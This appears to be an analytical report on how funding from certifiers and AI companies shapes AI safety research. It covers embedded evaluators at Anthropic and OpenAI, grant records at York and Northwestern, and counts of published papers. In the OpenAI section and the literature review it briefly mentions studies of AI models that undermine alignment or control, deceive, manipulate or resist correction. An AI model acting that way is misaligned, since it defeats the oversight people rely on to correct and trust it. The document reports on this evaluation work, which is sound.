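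### What AI safety and ethics researchers say about industry

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to learn why so few people in the field run studies with human participants. Industry influence came up incidentally.

The study recruited mainly among attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI and reports no response rate. About 71% of the survey respondents worked in academia. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the interviews mostly reflect outsiders' views of industry.

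Interviewees doubted that company research was neutral. A manager at a non-profit said that AI companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and thought people trusted the companies too readily because they employ the best scientists. But interviewees also valued companies' talent and their data on how people use AI. An academic wanted companies to run their risky studies more like universities do. A doctoral student said that some AI safety researchers are prejudiced against universities, believing that much of the good work has come from elsewhere. These researchers may find a company job attractive even without a higher salary.

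Funding affected which studies researchers ran. On a scale from 0 to 4, survey respondents rated lack of funding at 2.3 as an obstacle to research with human participants, just below lack of time at 2.6. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A sponsor could therefore have much more influence over experiments with people or robots than over theory, which researchers can often afford without a sponsor.

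Pressure on topics doesn't have to come from a sponsor, as supervisors could restrict students' choices too. One doctoral student had failed to interest an adviser in the social side of AI, and planned to "shoehorn in" those questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, which Power would recognise as decoupling.

Bo and colleagues also criticise the wording of some grant calls. They say that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project mainly targeted technical work on alignment, and that such calls discourage people who would study users. If they are right, some of the field's funders are steering researchers toward alignment. The survey had no questions about certifiers, so it cannot show whether certifiers' money steers researchers away from alignment.

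### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can instead see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

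METR placed six people at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their reports, Boero wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Three weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove without a veto. METR had assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. We know this because METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it did both in the report. Readers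 therefore have to trust METR on much of the evidence, as investors trust an auditor who has seen files they can't.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be trusted as a check on it. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR's disclosure makes its closeness to AI companies easier to judge, but these ties might still affect which risks its staff think worth investigating.

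*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, to embed staff, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. This arrangement is closer to ordinary assurance work than METR's role is, and it has the same weakness as the old system in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

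### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Each assessor works on its own part of the programme, which has rules on scope, publication, disputes and conflicts of interest.

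Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
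| Access | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Right to explain limits publicly | Yes | Yes |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

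OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal model, but they have only six weeks, and a research organisation earns its reputation through public reports. They may therefore prefer to study released models, even if the internal one is more dangerous. The agreement partly offsets this incentive by sending the complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

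OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the programme, pointing out that nobody forced OpenAI to start it and that the company chose credible partners.

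By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the restriction might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against their users. If Meinke is right, this is an agenda effect, because OpenAI narrowed what Apollo could study without altering its findings. Outsiders learned of the restriction because one party complained in public, which a doctoral student with a company stipend would find much harder to do.

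These agreements put assessors inside the companies that build AI, whereas the steering claim is about certifiers and universities. They are still relevant to its assumption that people who do assurance work will avoid alignment because nobody can check the answers. Apollo and Transluce are both spending their time inside OpenAI on alignment. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. Such claims would also give outside assessors something to test. If the method works, certifiers could sell alignment assessments too, and would have less commercial reason to prefer robots.

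## Grant records of certifiers that fund AI safety research

Of 43 AI safety projects that three assurance organisations have helped to fund through universities, 19 concern physical machines and only one concerns a general AI model. Lloyd's Register Foundation's money went through the University of York, mostly to research on machines such as cars, ships and robots, while UL Research Institutes' money went through Northwestern University, almost entirely to research on software. If the steering claim is right, assurance funding moves research toward both physical systems and auditable questions, but these grants suggest that a sponsor can cause one shift without the other.

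| Sponsor | University partner | Published amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register Foundation | York | £13.9 million | 2017–2028 | about £1.3 million |
| UL Research Institutes | Northwestern | $7 million | three years from 2022 | about $2.3 million |
| DNV | York | £750,000 | four years from 2025 | about £190,000 |

The table covers only three sponsors, which is too few to describe the whole industry. It leaves out other large certifiers, such as the TÜV companies, Bureau Veritas and SGS, whose grants may look different.

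### How a review of robotics led to a centre at York

In 2016 Lloyd's Register Foundation concluded in a review that the difficulty of assuring and regulating the safety of robots and autonomous systems was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them. The foundation owns a company that sells assurance, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But the conclusion was also reasonable. According to the University of York, some organisations building these machines were unfamiliar with established safety engineering. Certifiers were not the only ones who wanted better methods. Rolls-Royce, which was developing technology for autonomous ships, welcomed the programme that followed.

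The Assuring Autonomy International Programme began at York in January 2018. It gave part of its money to "demonstrator projects", many at other universities, which tested ways to show that a particular kind of system was safe. In July 2018 it offered as many as ten projects up to £500,000 each, according to the University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018).

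The University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019) describes five projects that won money a year later:

- Oxford would build vehicles that could explain their own decisions.
- The Australian National University would work toward an automatic safety rating for autonomous systems, like the ratings that new cars get from crash tests.
- Sheffield and York would study how to keep factory workers safe beside robots that have no cage around them.
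- Virginia, Carnegie Mellon and York would study how a self-driving car can safely hand control back to a person.
- Hertfordshire would investigate whether a machine that people find socially credible is also better at keeping them safe.

The Australian rating is the closest to something a certifier could sell. The Hertfordshire project is much further from a commercial test because it is about how people respond to a machine's social behaviour.

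The programme eventually funded 26 demonstrators for more than £5.5 million in total, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. That averages about £210,000 each. If the programme spent its full £12 million budget, roughly £6.5 million went to York's own research, training and guidance for engineers. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports 169 peer-reviewed papers and training for over 1,000 people.

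In April 2024 York and the foundation launched the Centre for Assuring Autonomy to continue the work. The centre lists ships, cars, and health and social care as its priorities.

### Three totals for one partnership

The three published totals for the York partnership overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The first programme had a budget of £12 million, with £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation and £2 million from York. The present centre describes itself as a £10 million partnership. The foundation values its own grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, a period that covers both the programme and the centre.

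If £10 million of that grant went to the first programme, £3.9 million remains for the centre. York or other partners would have to supply the other £6.1 million of the centre's £10 million, perhaps partly as staff time and laboratories. In that case, the whole partnership is worth £22 million, and the foundation pays 63% of it.

The £10 million might instead be the foundation's original pledge, repeated in descriptions of the new centre. In that case the known total is £15.9 million, of which the foundation pays 87%. The published figures fit either reading, so £13.9 million is the safest measure of what the foundation contributed.

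This comes to about £1.3 million a year, a tenth of the foundation's income in the year to June 2025. The length of the commitment may matter more than its size. In eleven years, someone could finish a doctorate in the group, get an academic post and supervise a student. In Holman and Bruner's model, a sponsor's early advantage lasts because newcomers learn from the people it funded.

### UL's partnership with Northwestern

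UL and Northwestern began working together in 2020 to map how machine learning affects people's health and safety. Two years later they set up a joint hub, the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). UL Research Institutes' *Underwriters Laboratories and Northwestern University Launch Research Hub Supporting Safety, Equity* (2022) announced $7 million over three years, as well as expertise. Northwestern hosted the hub, but the two organisations jointly led its research and operations, so UL could influence the agenda after providing the money.

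Chris Cramer, then UL's chief research officer, explained the arrangement in *New Member Spotlight*, an interview with UIDP, an association that connects universities and companies. He said that when an area was new to UL, "an effective approach is to fund a partner", and that UL had done this with Northwestern. UL expected to raise its research spending from $30 million a year to more than $250 million, using money from its testing and certification business. CASMI's budget, about $2.3 million a year, would be roughly 1% of the higher figure.

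CASMI started its first projects in spring 2022. In August it opened a call for more, and in November it chose eight projects involving seven institutions. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the eight shared $2.2 million and that each could receive up to $275,000 over two years. Eight grants of $275,000 total $2.2 million, so every team seems to have received the maximum.

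The centre was still active in November 2024, when it won a Chicago innovation award. But the newest item on CASMI's *News* page is from December 2024, shortly before the three years of promised funding ended. Its website still described the collaboration with UL in the present tense in June 2026, but UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety*, an account of the institute's current AI research, did not mention Northwestern in November 2026. The partnership may simply have lapsed, as neither organisation appears to have announced that it ended.

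If so, researchers could use CASMI's grants to test whether funding redirects academics' work. They could compare what the winners of the 2022 call published before, during and after their grants with what the unsuccessful applicants published over the same years. The call funded only eight projects, too few to reveal a small effect, but researchers might still notice if most of the winners had taken up a new subject and then dropped it.

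### Sorting 43 projects

In this count, a project is embodied if it studies a physical machine or the software that controls one. Projects whose titles don't clearly refer to a machine count as not embodied, unless the funder has described one. A project is downstream if it studies AI in a named use, such as driving or social work, and upstream if it studies a general AI model. Some projects are neither upstream nor downstream, such as those building a tool to record where data came from.

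The University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* groups the 26 York projects by industry. All of them are downstream.

| Industry | Embodied | Not embodied |
|---|---|---|
| Health and social care | Robots for assisted living; assistive robots in healthcare; social credibility | Machine learning in healthcare; ambulance response; human factors; an "AI clinician"; medication management; autonomous incidents; trustworthy assurance; explanations for people |
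| Cars | Shared control; automatic safety rating; explaining decisions; adapting engineering processes | None |
| Ships | Boundaries of autonomy; unmanned marine systems; regulation and liability | None |
| Manufacturing | Robots that work beside people; flexible manufacturing | None |
| Mining and quarrying | Drones for inspecting mines; linked systems in quarries | None |
| Space | Autonomy in space | None |
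| Farming | Farm robots | None |
| Aviation | Drones for remote inspection | Decision tools for air traffic control |

CASMI's *Projects* covers 16 projects from the two rounds that UL supported:

- *A named use*: assistive robotics, predictive policing, road safety data, tutoring for people with low literacy, stress during pregnancy, online recommendations for people with mental illnesses, decisions in social work, and manipulative design in consumer products
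- *A general model*: the risks of adapting large pre-trained models to new tasks
- *Neither*: biased data, more stable data systems, records of where data came from, tests of AI explanations, tools for describing human situations to machines, scenarios of AI's effects on society, and ways to measure AI's impact

The remaining project is DNV's, which is about ships that navigate themselves.

| Funded through | Projects | Embodied | Downstream | Upstream | Neither |
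|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, with Lloyd's Register Foundation | 26 | 17 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Northwestern, with UL | 16 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| York, with DNV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 19 | 35 | 1 | 7 |

Some projects could reasonably be classified differently. York's medication project counts as not embodied, but it would be embodied if the AI controlled a drug pump instead of advising a nurse. CASMI's road safety project compared data on rural and urban areas. It counts as not embodied because it studied data, not vehicles, though bad data could cause a vehicle to make errors. Reclassifying both would raise the embodied total from 19 to 21.

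CASMI's researchers also developed a way to improve stress tests for autonomous vehicles, although no project title mentions vehicles. Counting that work would bring the total to 22, just over half. The combined share is therefore too uncertain to support a strong argument. The difference between the universities is much larger, since about two-thirds of the demonstrators York funded concern machines, compared with at most three of the 16 at Northwestern.

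The classification of the only upstream project is also debatable. Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed to study what happens when developers adapt large models such as GPT-3 to particular tasks. Unfair treatment of some groups, or poor performance on unfamiliar data, can carry over from the original model. The project counts as upstream because these problems begin in the original model, but someone who classified it by the later task would find no upstream projects.

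A count of projects also leaves out the work that York's own staff did with the first programme's money. In 2022 York published a procedure for assuring the safety of any product that uses machine learning. Its examples included robots and driverless cars, but engineers could also apply it to software that reads medical scans. The count also gives every project equal weight, though DNV's agreement is worth more than three times as much as the average York demonstrator.

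### Measurable questions about software

A preference for auditable questions explains UL's choices better than a preference for physical systems such as robots, because 15 of the 16 projects it funded were software projects. The projects on auditable questions include one by Romila Pradhan at Purdue University to diagnose bias in the data that machine learning systems use, and one by a team at Northwestern on formal specifications (precise statements of what a machine must do) for assistive robots.

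But some of UL's projects don't fit this pattern. Nicholas Diakopoulos at Northwestern and Natali Helberger at the University of Amsterdam asked people from varied backgrounds to write scenarios about how AI might affect society. The scenarios were not meant to predict the future, so no one could mark them right or wrong. Kenneth Holstein at Carnegie Mellon studied decisions in social work, where the data that people use to judge an AI system are often imperfect stand-ins for what matters. This research may show why a system that passes a test can still make bad decisions, and a certifier would not obviously profit from that finding.

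UL's preference for measurement seems clearer when it chooses the subject itself. In January 2024, UL Research Institutes (2024) opened a $7 million grants programme covering several kinds of safety, whose topics its own institutes choose. The University of Manitoba's *Discoveries in Safety Grants Program* lists one topic from the digital institute as how to produce digital safety labels for the public, along with detailed reports on matters such as privacy and cybersecurity. UL has experience with labels because its business arm certifies consumer products.

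These grants could pay up to $200,000 a year for three years, or $600,000 in total, more than twice CASMI's limit. Researchers without a strong attachment to a subject would therefore have had more incentive to work on labels. This isn't evidence that the grants redirected research, because the winners may already have been working on measuring digital safety. Nor does it support the idea that UL wanted research on robots, since the topic was digital products.

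The comparison resembles the one between tobacco executives and scientists at the Center for Indoor Air Research, but it is harder to interpret because UL also helped lead CASMI and the two sets of grants began at different times. UL may have asked for labels in 2024 because it had concluded from CASMI's early work that the public needed them.

### Who chose the topics at York

Lloyd's Register Foundation chose robots and autonomous systems as a subject, and then chose the University of York, which already worked on their safety. York had specialised in safety engineering decades before the foundation was established in 2012, so the foundation's money cannot explain that specialism. For York's established staff, this is much better evidence that the foundation selected researchers already working in the field than that it changed what they studied.

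DNV also chose a group whose work it liked. DNV says in *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* that it first learned of York's research over a decade ago and found York's approach close to its own. Senior DNV staff visited York the year before the agreement and found that the two organisations did much the same kind of work. This is consistent with a sponsor helping a familiar group grow, but not with one drawing theorists away from alignment research.

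York's partners are a better place to look for redirection. The 2018 call covered only the safety of robotics and autonomous systems, so an alignment theorist would have had little reason to apply, but a roboticist might have. For example, a team might have planned to make a delivery robot faster until a grant led it to study how to keep the robot from hitting pedestrians. That shift from performance to safety would be an agenda effect. Most people would welcome it, and it would take nobody away from alignment.

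Under DNV's agreement, York researchers will develop patterns for safety cases, which engineers can adapt from one ship to another. DNV's researchers will work closely with the company's classification experts and help check whether the safety requirements are practical for operators and regulators. The academics therefore have to produce something a certifier can use, even if they choose how to do it. DNV's commercial connection to the university is more direct than that of Lloyd's Register, which is connected through a charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation.

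Lloyd's Register competes with DNV to classify ships, so the York group's help to DNV counts against the idea that the foundation set up the group to give its own company an advantage. So does York's decision to make its guidance freely available. Certifiers as a whole might still gain if better methods led more shipowners to seek certification.

The agreement also pays for two full-time doctoral students, whose research DNV could probably redirect more cheaply than that of experienced scientists. But the places are in a doctoral centre devoted to the safety of autonomous systems, so a student who wanted to work on alignment would probably have applied elsewhere. A student who did join the centre might well have studied ships without DNV's funding.

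### Who chose the topics at Northwestern

Judging by Cramer's account, Northwestern had less of an established safety group for UL to select. UL funded the university partly because UL itself was new to the subject. The two organisations then listed about 200 research questions they thought needed answering to assess the safety of AI systems. According to CASMI's *Research Roadmap*, funded projects were supposed to improve this list or fill a need in the evaluation framework behind it.

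Under that framework, an evaluator first gathers facts about a system's data, its algorithms and how people use it, then assesses the system's effects on people against the goals and values of the field that uses it. This suits a system that helps social workers, because social work has a purpose to judge it against. The framework is much harder to apply to a general model with no settled use, which may help explain why CASMI supported eight downstream projects and only one upstream project.

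We can't tell how much of this choice came from UL. Kristian Hammond, the Northwestern computer scientist who led CASMI, said in Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024) that researchers must understand a system's impact in the world before they can say whether its developers acted responsibly. An academic with that view has good reason to study real uses regardless of who pays for the research.

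In June 2023, according to CASMI, Hammond also dismissed warnings of human extinction from AI, one of the worries behind alignment research, as "shockingly overly dramatic" and said they distracted from the real problem. Someone with those opinions would be unlikely to turn CASMI into an alignment centre even with unrestricted money. UL might have preferred a partner who thought this way, but Hammond made the remarks three years after the partnership began, so they don't show what UL knew or wanted in 2020.

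Personal connections may have influenced the awards too. Northwestern researchers led or co-led three of the eight projects from the open call. Stevie Chancellor, who led another at the University of Minnesota, had been a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern. Cramer told UIDP that UL's partnerships had historically been "a bit relationship-driven". Even when anyone can apply, people who already know the centre are more likely to hear about the call and understand what the centre wants.

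### Public money for the York group

The York group has attracted public funding that may match its original grant from the foundation. In 2023, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, chose York to run a doctoral training centre on the safety of autonomous systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* reports that UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 such centres in AI. An even split would give each almost £10 million, though York's share could be quite different.

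The foundation says the doctoral centre builds on the methods of the programme it funded, and that the programme's team had identified the need to train more people. Public money thus rewarded a group for work that a certifier's foundation had helped fund. Holman and Bruner warned about this mechanism when they added a public agency to their model. Such rewards could make the foundation's influence considerably larger than £13.9 million suggests.

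UKRI might have chosen York even without the foundation's help, because the group had three decades of relevant experience. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy also reported an award of more than £3 million in 2020 from a UKRI programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. If York could attract this money on its own record, the foundation's grant changed less than its size suggests. To find out which explanation is better, one would need to read the reviewers' comments or compare York with a similar safety group that had no money from a certifier.

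The doctoral centre could also influence how its students think about AI safety. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, said when York won the money that "we already have systems and methodologies in place to address issues of safety". Established methods are a sensible starting point for a hospital robot, but alignment researchers are still looking for methods they can rely on. A student who spends four years applying established methods to machines may come to think that AI safety mostly means applying them well. But York taught safety engineering long before certifiers funded its AI research, so any such influence comes at least partly from the discipline.

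### General AI models since 2022

The timing of these grants makes the shortage of upstream projects less surprising. York funded its demonstrators between 2018 and 2023, and CASMI chose its second group in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Far fewer academics were studying the safety of general models then than now. Even a sponsor with no preference might have funded only a few upstream projects, so one out of 43 is weak evidence that certifiers avoided the subject.

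UL's digital institute has since formed a partnership with the Allen Institute for AI to test the Allen Institute's open language model, including by trying to make it misbehave, according to UL Research Institutes' *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches*. By November 2026, the digital institute's research covered whether chatbots respond correctly and safely, how to detect AI-generated images and other media, and how to evaluate AI agents. Much of this research is upstream. UL therefore moved closer to the systems that alignment researchers study, without moving toward robots.

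UL could pay for a great deal of research on auditable questions, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, without funding any alignment research on the aims of very capable models.

The York group has also taken up general models, so eleven years of funding from a certifier's foundation has evidently not confined it to robots. John McDermid, the group's director, helped review the UK government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. In December 2024 the group published a paper on guardrails, which limit what a model can do or say, and its researchers have since written more about frontier AI.

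In April 2025 the centre won new funding to work out how to use frontier AI safely in fully autonomous driving systems. Under the sorting rules, this project would count as embodied and downstream because the model helps to drive a car. But the car's safety could depend on how the general model behaves in situations no one anticipated, which is also a central concern in upstream research.

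## Publication counts and the size of other AI safety funding

The AI safety grants that Lloyd's Register Foundation, UL and DNV make to universities add up to about $4.3 million a year, based on average yearly rates. One philanthropic funder committed $351 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Certifiers' money is therefore too small to displace much alignment research across the field, though it could matter in one department or a small country. Publication counts suggest that AI companies influence research more than certifiers do, drawing it toward alignment and the testing of general models.

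### What AI companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities that do a lot of AI research. Of 9,439 papers dated January 2020 to March 2025, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

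The sorting had three steps:

1. A keyword search kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust". This removed about half of them.
2. A language model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, and rejected most of them.
3. A language model read the titles and abstracts of the 1,178 survivors and put each paper in one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability, policy, or privacy and security.

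Each paper could go in only one category, so a paper that tested an alignment method had to count as either testing or alignment. This makes the category totals rougher than the total for safety as a whole.

Companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and testing, and both categories grew quickly. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Safety made up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

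They also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight risky uses and behaviours of AI products. Five of the eight appear below, with credit divided in the same way.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False or inaccurate answers | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

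Companies wrote roughly 30% of the papers in the collection, but 46% of those on inaccurate answers and only 13% of those on misinformation. Commercial incentives could explain this, since customers notice when a chatbot gets things wrong, whereas misinformation often harms people who never bought the product.

Together, the eight subjects made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Those figures are probably too low, because the search used few words. For medicine, it used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet they hardly studied these subjects more than the companies did, which suggests that profit isn't the only reason for the neglect. Academics may lack the data, because the companies hold the records of what users ask and how models reply. When companies share data with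 academics, they usually want to approve any publication, according to Strauss and colleagues.

Publishing few papers doesn't prove that companies do little research. A firm may study closely how its product affects users without publishing the results. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have published less for competitive reasons.

### Why AI companies pull the other way

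Strauss and colleagues count work on making a model helpful and functional as alignment, along with work on deception and power-seeking. Much of what they call alignment is also product development, because the general models that AI companies sell are worth more if they do what customers ask. It overlaps only partly with the harder problem of controlling systems more capable than their developers, so their figures may overstate how much companies publish on that problem.

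An AI company has less reason to publish a study showing that people become dependent on its chatbot than to publish upstream safety research, since users' lawyers could cite the study. A certifier would welcome more research on products in use, because it sells checks on them. AI companies' interests therefore push academics towards upstream safety, while certifiers' interests push them towards downstream safety.

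Both industries have reason to favor tests, though. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers, and estimated that only 15–35% dealt substantively with products in use. An academic who designs a test for a general model could hope for funding from an AI company and perhaps, in a few years, from a certifier too. So if the field is drifting toward auditable questions, certifiers may not be the cause.

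If certifiers did draw academics toward deployed systems, they would help fill the gap that Strauss and colleagues complain about. But their study couldn't have detected this, because its six universities don't include York or Northwestern, and its search terms (such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer") would miss most papers about ships and robots.

The study also can't show why companies publish what they do. It attributes their choices to commercial incentives and to a school of thought focused on unlikely but catastrophic events. It argues that this philosophy spread from AI companies to universities, partly through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. A paper count can't separate the two causes, because a researcher who fears catastrophe and one who wants a better product might both publish on alignment.

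### Peer-reviewed safety research looks different

A count based on academic journals and conferences gives nearly the opposite result. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed up the references of 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383.

The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to stop a system from misreading a blurred or unusual picture. The smallest of the eight groups, and the closest to alignment, dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering.

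The review's method makes alignment research look scarcer than it is, so its results are weak evidence that academics neglect alignment. Alignment researchers often publish first as preprints, which are not peer reviewed, or on forums such as the AI Alignment Forum. The review excluded forums and included only preprints found through references.

The review also left out papers whose results apply only to a very specific use, which would probably exclude a study of how to certify a farm robot. It therefore likely undercounts both kinds of research that the steering claim is about, and we can't use it to compare their sizes.

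*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a follow-up, corrects part of this by adding papers, including preprints, from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers up to July 2025. The safety collection grew to 1,780 papers. If it contains all of the original 383, nearly four in five of its papers come from the added sources, so its balance of topics depends heavily on which laboratories and researchers were chosen. The follow-up keeps the rule against narrow applications, so it still leaves out much of what certifiers fund.

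The follow-up compares those papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that had already happened, while the safety papers focused more on risks from future capabilities. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% of the papers showed almost no engagement.

These two fields share some concerns, including transparency and weak governance, yet papers in each rarely cite the other. An engineer who certifies ships has even less in common with an alignment theorist. Displacement requires many people to be choosing between the two careers, and this separation makes that less likely. But this is an inference from what people write, and someone may be open to a job in a field they never cite.

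How much certifier-funded papers could change such counts depends more on the rules for inclusion than on the amount of funding. York's first programme with Lloyd's Register Foundation reported 169 peer-reviewed papers. If a future mapping added them all to the 1,780 already counted, they would make up about 9% of the new total, and alignment's share would fall without any drop in alignment research.

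### AI companies' money, jobs and data

The share of papers acknowledging industry funding at ten leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The conferences covered subjects such as computer vision, language and machine learning. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) takes these figures from Scopus, a database that extracts funders' names from papers' acknowledgements.

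Industry's share looks small compared with that of public and non-profit funders, who supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. But the industry-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Companies may pick researchers who were already successful, so this difference doesn't show that their money made the papers better.

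The study found only small differences in subject. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. Papers with public or non-profit funding were somewhat more theoretical. These differences could reflect a modest effect of funding on research agendas, but they could also reflect a division of labour in which companies fund applied work and governments fund theory.

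The database misses a good deal:

- It doesn't include NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.
- It records only funding that authors acknowledge, so it leaves out much of the free computing, access to models and paid consulting that companies provide.
- It ends in 2022, before most of the growth in research on chatbots.
- It doesn't separate safety research from other AI research.

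It would also misclassify certifiers' grants. Gnewuch and Ruas counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Lloyd's Register Foundation is a charity and UL Research Institutes is a non-profit, so a robot paper that either funded should count as non-industry research, even though a certification business supplied the money.

AI companies' ties to academics look much closer when researchers count people instead of papers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. This measure exaggerates current influence because it would count a professor who spent one summer at Google in 2009. Acknowledgements in papers understate that influence.

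Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The five include a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. One of the two researchers who mapped safety and ethics papers works at both Google DeepMind and a university, and discloses it. Such ties don't make the research wrong, but they show how common it is for researchers to also work for AI companies. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers that companies and universities wrote together, although academics often move to company laboratories and back.

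Companies can also influence academics they don't employ by controlling access to data, as audit firms do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that technology firms' research budgets are far larger than those of the best-funded university groups.

Casper and colleagues describe another reason researchers favour measurable questions, one that doesn't depend on a sponsor. AI researchers organise much of their work around benchmarks, standard tests that let them compare models. For example, developers can fairly easily find and remove a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler prejudices remain in how it associates words and ideas. Researchers then make faster progress on the part of the problem that benchmarks measure. Anyone who found AI academics moving toward auditable questions would have to rule out this reliance on benchmarks as the cause before attributing the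 shift to certifiers.

### Budgets side by side

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with other funders to support outside researchers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project awarded £27 million in its first round, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives its contribution as $7.5 million. The table uses the exchange rate these two figures imply, about $1.34 to the pound.

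| Funder and purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
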